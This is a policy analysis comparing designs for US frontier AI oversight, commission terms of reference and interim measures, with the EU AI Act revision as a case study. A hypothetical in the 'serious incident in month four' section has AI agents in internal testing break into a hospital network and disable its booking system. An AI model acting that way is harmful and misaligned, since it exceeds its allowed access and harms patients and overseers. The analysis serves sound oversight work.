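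| | One regulator or several? | Where it sits | Who pays | Power before release | Who chooses its heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | One office, plus private verifiers | Commerce Department | Developers hire the verifiers | No approval needed, but emergency suspension | Secretary of Commerce |
| FINRA-style body | One private body with a federal supervisor | Outside government | Industry | Voluntary review, later compulsory | Unsettled |
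| Sunstein's commission | One, with several members | Independent, if the courts allow it | Perhaps industry | Emergency orders; licensing left open | Not specified |
| Sanders and Casar | One, with a scientific board | A new department | Presumably taxpayers | Approval required | Presumably the president, with Senate consent |
| OpenAI | CAISI, plus certified private assessors | Commerce Department | Taxpayers fund CAISI | Compulsory tests, no veto | Not specified, but the director reports to a cabinet member |

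The designs differ most on whether the government can stop a model's release, and the leading companies also disagree about this. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could block a model from its first day.

Funding is nearly as contentious. Nguyen and colleagues compare an industry-funded evaluator to the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 crisis. FINRA requires public governors to outnumber industry governors, but Nguyen and colleagues note that the public governors can develop their own conflicts of interest over time. They propose dividing the funding by function. Neutral funders would pay for writing the standards, industry would pay for shared testing tools, and public-interest institutions would test the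 models.

Private assessors may not be necessary. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of OpenAI's plan, Khan (2026) argues that government testers could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier companies. She also points out that OpenAI's compulsory test would only be as strong as CAISI's staffing, because companies could go ahead when CAISI is late.

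The Hugging Face breach shows the differences between the designs more clearly than the table does. The breach involved an unreleased model, so a review 30 days before release would probably have come too late to prevent it. OpenAI's compulsory test would have the same problem, though its plan also includes periodic assessments of powerful models in internal use. The FRONTIER Act covers internal use and requires developers to report a loss of control, so OpenAI would at least have had to tell the government about the breach. Only the Sanders and Casar bill would have required OpenAI to submit a plan before it built the model, and nobody knows whether officials would have foreseen the problem from that plan.

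### The constitutional limit on independent agencies

In American law, an independent agency is usually one whose heads the president can't dismiss simply for disagreeing with him. In 1935 the Supreme Court let Congress require the president to have a reason, such as neglect of duty, for dismissing them. Sunstein writes that the Court has recently thrown the whole idea "into the constitutional garbage heap", with an exception for the Federal Reserve and possibly a few others. He thinks it unlikely, though not impossible, that Congress could now create an independent AI commission.

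This removes much of the choice between creating an independent agency and placing oversight within a department. Congress could still create a commission with five members, but the president could probably dismiss any who refused to approve a model he wanted released. Some politicians still propose independence. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed wants an independent AI safety agency, according to Crowell & Moring.

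Sunstein suggests that a president could publicly promise to respect the members' protection from removal. Nobody could enforce that promise, and it wouldn't commit a later president. Congress has firmer options that don't depend on limiting dismissals, such as requiring the regulator to publish its test results and its heads to give written reasons when they overrule their technical staff. These requirements wouldn't prevent a president from getting his way, but they would make it harder to hide.

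A private body avoids the dismissal problem, but it would probably need government supervision to enforce its decisions. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private organisation can't use that much government power unsupervised. A similar body for AI could test models on its own, but federal officials would probably have to approve any decision to block one, and the president might be able to dismiss those officials.

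Congress could still protect the members of the review commission, because they would only give advice and wouldn't exercise the executive power that the president is entitled to control.

### Choosing members with industry knowledge

Many of the experts in testing frontier models work at the companies that build them, so Baird would give some developers seats. The 2026 jobs bill instead excludes anyone with "any personal or financial interest" in the commission's duties. Read literally, that might rule out anyone whose pension fund owns shares in Google or Microsoft.

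A workable rule would exclude current employees and contractors of frontier developers and anyone who directly owns shares or options in those companies, but would allow holdings in diversified funds. Companies could still send engineers to explain how their systems work. The commission would lose some up-to-date knowledge, but its members would not be voting on a regulator for their own employers. Technology executives on the national security AI commission had a similar conflict when they voted on federal research spending.

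The rule should also bar members from working for AI companies for a year or two after they serve. A member who hopes to join one next year has a reason to avoid offending the industry now, and a ban would weaken that reason. The ban would also put off some good candidates, so Congress would have to pay members properly.

### Unreleased models and trade secrets

A commission on regulatory structure needs to know what testers can find out, how long they take and what companies withhold from them, but it doesn't need to test models itself. Nguyen and colleagues report that outside evaluators now get access at a company's discretion, one release at a time and under a non-disclosure agreement. Those agreements would be among the most useful documents a commission could obtain, along with records of models that companies delayed because of a test result.

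Companies will say, often correctly, that some of this is a trade secret. But Khan warns that OpenAI's plan allows redactions broad enough to cover almost anything. She wants companies to file an unredacted version with a regulator, and someone to rule on disputed redactions. A commission could use the same arrangement, with a retired judge deciding disputes within two weeks so that they don't use up the commission's time.

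The commission also needs a rule for approving subpoenas. If both co-chairs have to sign, as in the 2026 bill, either party's co-chair can protect a company by refusing. A majority vote is safer on a commission split evenly between the parties, since it still requires support from both but doesn't depend on one person.

### Classified findings

Some evidence will be too dangerous to publish, such as a test showing that a model can help design a biological weapon. Nguyen and colleagues note that no FINRA examination has produced information that was a national security asset. They recommend three levels of disclosure for a permanent regulator: public ratings, findings shared only with the company, and classified details of what a model can do. They want these levels in place before the first classified finding, because officials tend to classify more when nobody has set limits.

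The review commission would have a smaller version of this problem. Security clearances can take months, so a commission with a six-month deadline needs some members and staff who already hold them. It should also put classified evidence in an annex and keep every recommendation in the public report. Readers can then judge whether the public evidence supports the choice of regulator. Australians couldn't do this after their government withheld its rapid review.

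### Working with other countries

Only the executive branch can negotiate with foreign governments, so a commission created by Congress can't answer Baird's fourth question by itself. But it can decide whether the regulator would be able to work with foreign counterparts, which depends on provisions such as legal permission to exchange confidential test results and a rule on when to accept another country's tests.

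The choice of structure also affects how other governments respond. Nguyen and colleagues expect allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept standards from a body funded by American industry, and suggest reserving seats for them. Hassabis hopes the body he proposes could become the basis for international standards, according to PYMNTS's *Google DeepMind Chief Calls for US-Led Body to Test Frontier AI Models*. A body funded by industry could play that role only if foreign governments believed the companies didn't control the results. But foreign representatives couldn't easily see classified American findings, so they might be asked to endorse tests without having read the most important results.

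### How much could change before the commission reports

AI progress is often measured by the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Several estimates from 2026, including one by Britain's AI Security Institute, suggest that this length doubles about every four months. At that rate, it grows by a factor of 2^(months/4), so six months brings one and a half doublings, or 2.8-fold growth. The table shows how much this growth depends on the doubling time.

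| Doubling time | Growth in 6 months | Growth in 1 year | Growth in 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4-fold | 16-fold | 256-fold |
| 4 months | 2.8-fold | 8-fold | 64-fold |
| 7 months | 1.8-fold | 3.3-fold | 11-fold |

Suppose AI models can do eight-hour tasks when the commission starts. If the length of the tasks they can do doubles every four months, they could do tasks of about 23 hours after six months, 64 hours (eight working days) after a year, and 512 hours (about three months of full-time work) after two years.

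These numbers are much less certain than the arithmetic behind them. METR, the American research group behind the best-known version of the measure, says that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours, a level the best models had reached by spring 2026. Completing a task half the time is also far from doing it dependably, and results from mostly software tasks may be a poor guide to other work. Most importantly for a regulator, danger doesn't rise in proportion to how long a model can work. A model that works eight times longer might be no more dangerous, or it might have crossed a critical threshold.

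A commission can plan for rapid change by separating advice that will date quickly from advice that will last. Details such as which tests to run or how much computing power should trigger the law could be out of date within a year. The question of whether the same official should both promote and regulate an industry has changed little since Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission. The commission should therefore spend most of its time on structure and recommend who can change the details and how fast.

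The legislative calendar also matters. If Congress passed a copy of the 2023 bill at the end of March 2027, members would take their seats by mid-May, and the final report would arrive in May 2028, in the middle of a presidential campaign. One party leader could delay the report further by appointing someone late, because the bill counts the deadline from the date every member is in place.

Even March may be optimistic, since President Trump would have to sign the bill or Congress would have to override his veto. Congress created the national security AI commission through an annual defence bill, which presidents rarely veto. But it is probably too late to add a commission to the defence bill that Congress is finishing in December 2026, and the next one would normally pass a year later.

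### Specimen terms of reference

The following illustrative text combines parts of the two bills with the changes suggested above. No legislator or organisation has proposed it.

**Commission on Frontier AI Oversight: terms of reference (illustration)**

1. **Questions.** The Commission shall answer the following.
   - Which harms from frontier AI, if any, require federal regulation?
   - What functions would control those harms, and which existing bodies can perform them?
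   - Which structure would perform them best? The Commission shall compare the present arrangements with at least five alternatives, using criteria that it publishes in advance.
   - Under that structure, how many regulators should there be, where should they sit, who should pay for them, can they block a release, and who appoints and removes their heads?
   - How will the regulator see unreleased models, protect secrets and work with other countries?
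   - When, if ever, should federal law replace state law?
2. **Limits.** The Commission shall not decide who was to blame for a past incident. It shall not reopen duties that Congress enacts while it sits, but may recommend who should enforce them.
3. **Members.** Each of the four party leaders in Congress shall appoint three members within 30 days: one legislator from a relevant committee and two outsiders. At least three of the outsiders shall have experience in testing AI models. No member may work for a frontier developer, or own its shares or options directly, during the Commission's life or for a year afterwards.
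4. **Powers.** Seven of the twelve members may issue a subpoena. Federal agencies shall answer requests within 21 days. A retired judge shall rule on trade-secret claims within 14 days.
5. **Reports.** The clock starts 30 days after enactment, whether or not every seat is full.
   - Month 3: urgent measures that don't depend on the choice of regulator.
   - Month 6: a comparison of structures, for four weeks of public comment.
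   - Month 10: the final report, with the evidence and any dissents.
   - The Commission may extend the last deadline once, by up to 60 days. Only evidence may go in a classified annex.
6. **Draft bill.** The final report shall include a complete bill, identify the clauses that depend on one another, and explain how the regulator would work if the president can dismiss its heads at will.
7. **Follow-up.** Congress shall provide the full budget at the start, including enough for six members and a small staff to explain and defend the bill for six months after the final report.

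The Commission would have six members from each party, so it could deadlock over the main recommendation. Partly for that reason, it would have to publish a comparison of the possible structures by month six. Even if the members never agreed on one, Congress would have an account of what each involves.

Ten months is a tight schedule. The Wallis inquiry took about that long to redesign Australia's financial regulators, but it worked with agencies whose powers and staff were well known. The first question could easily take up most of the time if members disagree about how dangerous AI is. The chairs would have to let members who oppose regulation say so, and then ask them to help answer the remaining questions on the assumption that Congress will regulate anyway.

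### The case for legislating now

Many legislators would see ten more months of study as an excuse. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were already pressing congressional leaders in September for a vote on their own AI bill. Democrats formed a working group on AI three years ago, and Senator Hickenlooper told WFTV that people think "we haven't done anything" since. A spokeswoman for Chuck Schumer promised comprehensive legislation and a quick start in January.

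There is a good case for legislating on companies' duties before a commission reports. State, European and industry frameworks already share the same four duties, and even OpenAI supports compulsory testing and annual audits. Baird agrees that some steps shouldn't wait for her commission, including independent reviewers inside the companies and government safety reviews. Section 2 of the 2023 bill likewise stated that the commission was not meant to stop Congress from legislating before the commission reported.

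The case is weaker on who should enforce the duties. AP found in early December that Congress had no clear consensus on which core ideas would survive into a final bill. Trahan, one of the FRONTIER Act's two lead authors, may go ahead without the other, Obernolte, on a version that would override only weaker state laws, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues.

Passing the easy parts first can also do damage if they depend on the hard ones. Khan gives the example of a federal law that cancels state AI laws immediately but relies on tests and assessors that don't exist yet. California's law is already in force, so for some years companies could face fewer binding duties than before. Legislators could avoid this by keeping state laws in place until the federal regulator is operating.

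Congress could also impose urgent duties now, such as incident reporting, and leave the design of the permanent oversight structure to a commission. The next bill might then make permanent whichever office had received the incident reports in the meantime. Congress can reduce this risk by setting the interim powers to expire after the commission's final report, so that it has to choose the permanent structure deliberately.

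The delay does less harm than it appears to because government is divided. Trump opposes most binding limits on the industry and could veto them, so creating a powerful regulator may be impossible before a new president takes office in January 2029. A commission that reported in 2028 would have a bill ready by then, much as the Cyberspace Solarium Commission had text ready when the opportunity to legislate arose. If a serious incident changed Trump's mind earlier, Congress could use the interim comparison.

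But if Congress has the votes for a reasonable structure in spring 2027, it should pass that structure rather than wait for a commission to recommend a slightly better one, because the majority might be gone by the time the commission reports.

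## Keeping AI oversight working while a commission sits

If Congress created a commission in spring 2027, it would need about ten months to report, and a new regulator might not open for years after that. In the meantime, oversight of frontier AI would depend on existing bodies. Some test models but have no legal power over the companies, while others have legal powers but do little testing.

| Body | Tests frontier models? | Legal power over developers | Main risk in the interim period |
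|---|---|---|---|
| US testing centre (CAISI) | Yes, under voluntary agreements | None | Losing staff, money or independence |
| UK AI Security Institute | Yes, with developers' cooperation | None | Companies giving it less access |
| EU AI Office | Dedicated testing capacity due in 2027 | Can demand information; the Commission can fine | Lawmakers postponing or softening duties |
| State enforcers | No | Varies; California's attorney general can sue for penalties | Congress overriding state law |

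### Testers and enforcers

CAISI, now renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is in the weakest position because it has no permanent head. In April, the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and the head of NIST became acting director.

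In November, the AP report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) described other departures and noted that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told AP that a White House office now informally oversees the centre's staff. A month earlier, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* had relayed a report that three senior officials would move there, partly because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Critics fear that the White House could tone down findings the industry dislikes, others hope the move will bring the centre more money, and both could happen.

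These problems show how little protection a testing body has without a statute. They are not evidence about pending reform, since no commission is sitting and most of them seem to come from the administration's own decisions. In June the House Science Committee advanced a bill to write the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

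Britain's AI Security Institute has about eight times the American centre's budget, but it could still lose companies' cooperation if ministers created the regulator that the Commons business committee wants. The institute's findings could then lead to a ban on a model, so companies might start showing its researchers less as soon as ministers announced the plan.

The EU AI Office can demand information from developers, but a planned European centre for evaluating advanced models, focused on cybersecurity, is expected to start work only in 2027, according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026). Until then, the office will probably find it easier to get information from companies than to check it.

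American states impose duties that companies can't decline, but some of these duties haven't taken effect. From 1 January 2027, large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with Illinois's emergency management agency before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there. Annual independent audits begin a year later, according to Simmons & Simmons. A federal commission would sit while developers were deciding how much to spend preparing for those audits. Developers who expected Congress to override the Illinois law would have a reason to delay that spending.

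### How the EU revised its AI Act

The EU's revision of its AI Act is the best example so far of what happens while an AI reform is pending. The European Commission proposed the revision on 19 November 2025, according to PwC's *EU’s Digital Omnibus offers AI regulatory relief, but questions remain* (2026). Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, and the Council of member governments followed on 29 June. The regulation took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the Act's duties on high-risk AI were due to begin.

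| Duty | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products, such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on the output of generative systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| National regulatory sandboxes | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

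Developers of general-purpose models got no such delay. The revision also strengthened the AI Office, which can now inspect companies, make their commitments binding and impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*. These powers cover the AI systems the office supervises, including those a company builds on its own general-purpose model, so a frontier developer could face a stronger supervisor after the reform than before it.

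### Did the revision slow anyone down?

The governments responsible for enforcing the Act had fallen behind before anyone proposed revising it. They had until 2 August 2025 to name their national authorities, and *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most were behind schedule a week before the deadline. The proposal came more than three months later. The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) give late national authorities and late technical standards as reasons for the postponement.

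By March 2026, the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 countries, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). The proposal may have reduced the urgency for the other 19 governments, but they were already seven months late. Ireland was quicker to choose, designating 15 authorities and planning a national AI office to coordinate them by August 2026, according to Pollock's *EU AI Act in Ireland*.

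Standards are harder to judge, because the recitals confirm that they were late but don't show whether the bodies writing them slowed down after November 2025. The Commission did continue its own guidance work. On 19 May, during the negotiations, it published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, and on 20 July it adopted its final transparency guidelines, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*. This is some evidence that officials keep working when a reform is pending, though they might have finished sooner without one.

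For eight months, companies had to choose between preparing for August 2026 and counting on a delay. In later articles, lawyers warned them not to treat the revision as a general pause, which suggests the lawyers thought some clients might. These articles don't measure what companies did, and companies without standards to follow would have struggled to prepare anyway. None of this evidence isolates the revision's effect on national authorities, standards work or company compliance.

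A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is generally exempt unless its design changes significantly, so delaying the duties by 16 months also exempts systems first sold in that period. For example, a company that first sells a recruitment system in March 2027 would have had to meet the duties from the first sale under the old timetable, but can now keep selling the same design after December 2027 without meeting them. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

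Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that Brussels only gave itself more time. She thinks the Act overregulates, but someone who wants strict rules could make a similar complaint, since moving the date doesn't produce the missing standards. Lawmakers did improve one part of the plan. The Commission had wanted the start of the high-risk duties to depend on whether standards and other support were ready, as the law firm Cooley (2025) explained. The final text sets fixed dates, so companies have less to gain from slow progress on standards.

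### Learning about incidents and examining models

Baird wants her commission to say what emergency action the government can take in the meantime. But its first report would come after six months, and something could go wrong before then. Congress could instead put temporary measures in the statute that creates the commission.

A duty to report incidents would stop companies from deciding whether to tell the government. The law should set a deadline in hours and name the office that receives the reports, to avoid the delays that followed the Medicare breach. With a deadline that short, companies would have to report before they understood what had happened, and people who wanted to sue them might later obtain those reports. The receiving office would need enough staff to separate serious incidents from trivial ones.

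Guaranteed model access would replace the voluntary agreements with a requirement that companies let government testers examine their models, including those used only internally. Without it, a company could stop cooperating after an incident, when testers most need its help. Guaranteed access would also create a security risk, because more people could reach a valuable and possibly dangerous system, though testers could reduce this risk by working on the company's premises. Companies might also volunteer less information once their lawyers treated every visit as an inspection.

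### Keeping the testing centre staffed

A funding floor would prevent the testing centre from shrinking before its successor was ready. Congress would normally have to provide the money in a separate appropriations act as well as authorise it. Keeping the American centre at its present $10 million a year would cost $15 million over 18 months, while matching the British institute's budget would cost about $120 million. The main drawback is that the centre would keep its money even if it did poor work. A floor also wouldn't protect the centre's findings from political pressure, so Congress should require it to publish them, with exceptions for dangerous details.

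Staff retention terms would make experienced testers less likely to leave for industry while the commission decided their employer's future. Congress could pay a bonus to those who stay until the handover and guarantee them an equivalent job at the successor. The bonus would also reward people who had no plans to leave, and the guarantee would limit the new regulator's choice of staff. Neither measure would have stopped the administration from firing the centre's director.

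### What survives the handover

Interim duties need a savings clause that covers open incident files, test results and confidentiality obligations. As the earlier calculation showed, such a clause can make long cases much more likely to finish, but the successor inherits cases and promises it might not have chosen.

An expiry date would keep temporary rules from becoming permanent by neglect, but it would also give companies that dislike the rules a reason to block the permanent law until they expire. The date should be well after the commission's final report, perhaps 18 months later, so that a short delay in Congress doesn't end the rules.

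Congress also has to decide what happens if it misses that date. It could let incident reporting and model access continue for another two years while any stronger emergency powers lapse. If the interim law overrode state laws, the override could end on the same day. Companies that wanted one national rule would then have a reason to support a permanent law. But legislators could again avoid a vote, and the default might govern the industry for years. Britain's audit regulator, for example, spent seven years under arrangements that were meant to be temporary.

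The EU revision shows how a default can force a decision. Negotiators had expected a deal in late April 2026 but disagreed over the rules for products. Mondaq noted that the approaching August date put pressure on them to finish. If they had failed, most of the high-risk duties would have applied without the standards companies needed to follow. But lawmakers responded to the pressure by postponing the duties, and any legislature can also postpone a default it has set for itself.

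The last measure is an emergency report by the commission after an incident, so that legislators don't have to choose between waiting for the final report and rushing through a bill that nobody had checked against the incident. The law would need a trigger that doesn't depend on press coverage, such as a death, a developer's loss of control over a model for more than 24 hours, or a model's unauthorised entry into an outside computer system. If Congress set the trigger too low, the commission would spend its time on emergencies and never finish comparing structures.

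### A serious incident in month four

Suppose Congress creates the commission on 31 March 2027, using the specimen terms of reference. The commission starts work on 30 April and delivers its report on urgent measures on 30 July. On 10 August, agents in an internal test at a frontier developer break into a hospital group's network and shut down its booking system for two days. The developer realises on 12 August that its agents were responsible.

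Without interim measures, the company might have no federal duty to tell anyone about the incident. California could receive a report if the incident met the state's definition. The testing centre could ask to see the model, but the company's lawyers might advise it to refuse. The commission could issue a subpoena, but its mandate doesn't allow it to decide who was to blame. When Congress returned in September, party leaders would face demands to turn the commission into an investigation or to pass whichever AI bill was closest to a vote.

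With the measures in force, events could go as follows.

1. By 15 August, the company reports the incident to the testing centre, within a 72-hour deadline.
2. By 20 August, testers are examining the model and its activity logs on the company's premises. The centre still has people who can do this because Congress protected its budget and its staff stayed.
3. The same day, the centre confirms that the incident meets the trigger. If its head refuses, seven of the twelve commissioners can start the emergency report themselves.
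4. By 10 September, the commission tells Congress whether the interim duties worked, which powers were missing and what to change before the final report. Another body, such as a congressional committee, investigates the company's conduct.
5. On 30 October, or a few weeks later if the emergency has delayed it, the commission publishes its comparison of structures. It uses the hospital incident as one of its tests of each structure.

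None of this would have prevented the break-in. The testing centre also couldn't order the company to stop using the model, because reporting and access duties don't give it that power. The emergency report would probably have to discuss a short-term suspension order, similar to the 45-day provisional order in the FRONTIER Act. Congress could include such an order in the interim law from the start, but the administration might then veto the whole bill.

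The timing is also a reason not to leave these measures to the commission. Even if it had recommended all of them on 30 July, Congress would have had only eleven days to turn them into law before the incident.

### Do interim rules prejudge the answer?

The office that handles incident reports in the interim could end up with the permanent job simply because it already has the records, the trained staff and the contacts in industry. Choosing it would look cheaper than creating a new agency, even if the new agency would do the job better. The choice would also favour some of the five designs described earlier, since OpenAI's plan relies on the same centre.

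Congress can limit this effect by requiring that the commission get a copy of every report and that the records be transferable to any successor. It can also limit the interim duties to those that most of the designs would need. A regulator needs to know about incidents and be able to examine models whether it is a department, a regulatory commission or a supervised private body. The designs differ on licensing, so an interim office that started approving releases would have to hire staff and write procedures for a system that the commission might reject.

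Critics on the other side object that waiting favours the companies, which can keep releasing models under voluntary rules while the commission deliberates. The EU's experience gives this some support, because companies that bet on a delay got one, and many of their existing products will escape the postponed duties. But not all frontier developers want to wait. Several have asked for binding rules, and uncertainty about future law makes it harder for them to plan.

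Doing nothing would also influence the commission's choice. On 3 December, the White House announced dates for carrying out September's voluntary accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. By the time a commission reported in early 2028, auditors the companies had chosen could have been at work for more than a year. Replacing them with government testers would then mean dismantling an established system, however well or badly it worked.

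There is therefore a stronger case for acting early on incident reporting and model access, and for delaying licensing. Whether to introduce short suspension orders early is less clear. They would give officials real power over a company before anyone had settled which officials should have it, but a reporting duty alone would be of little use to a government that had just learned of a dangerous model.
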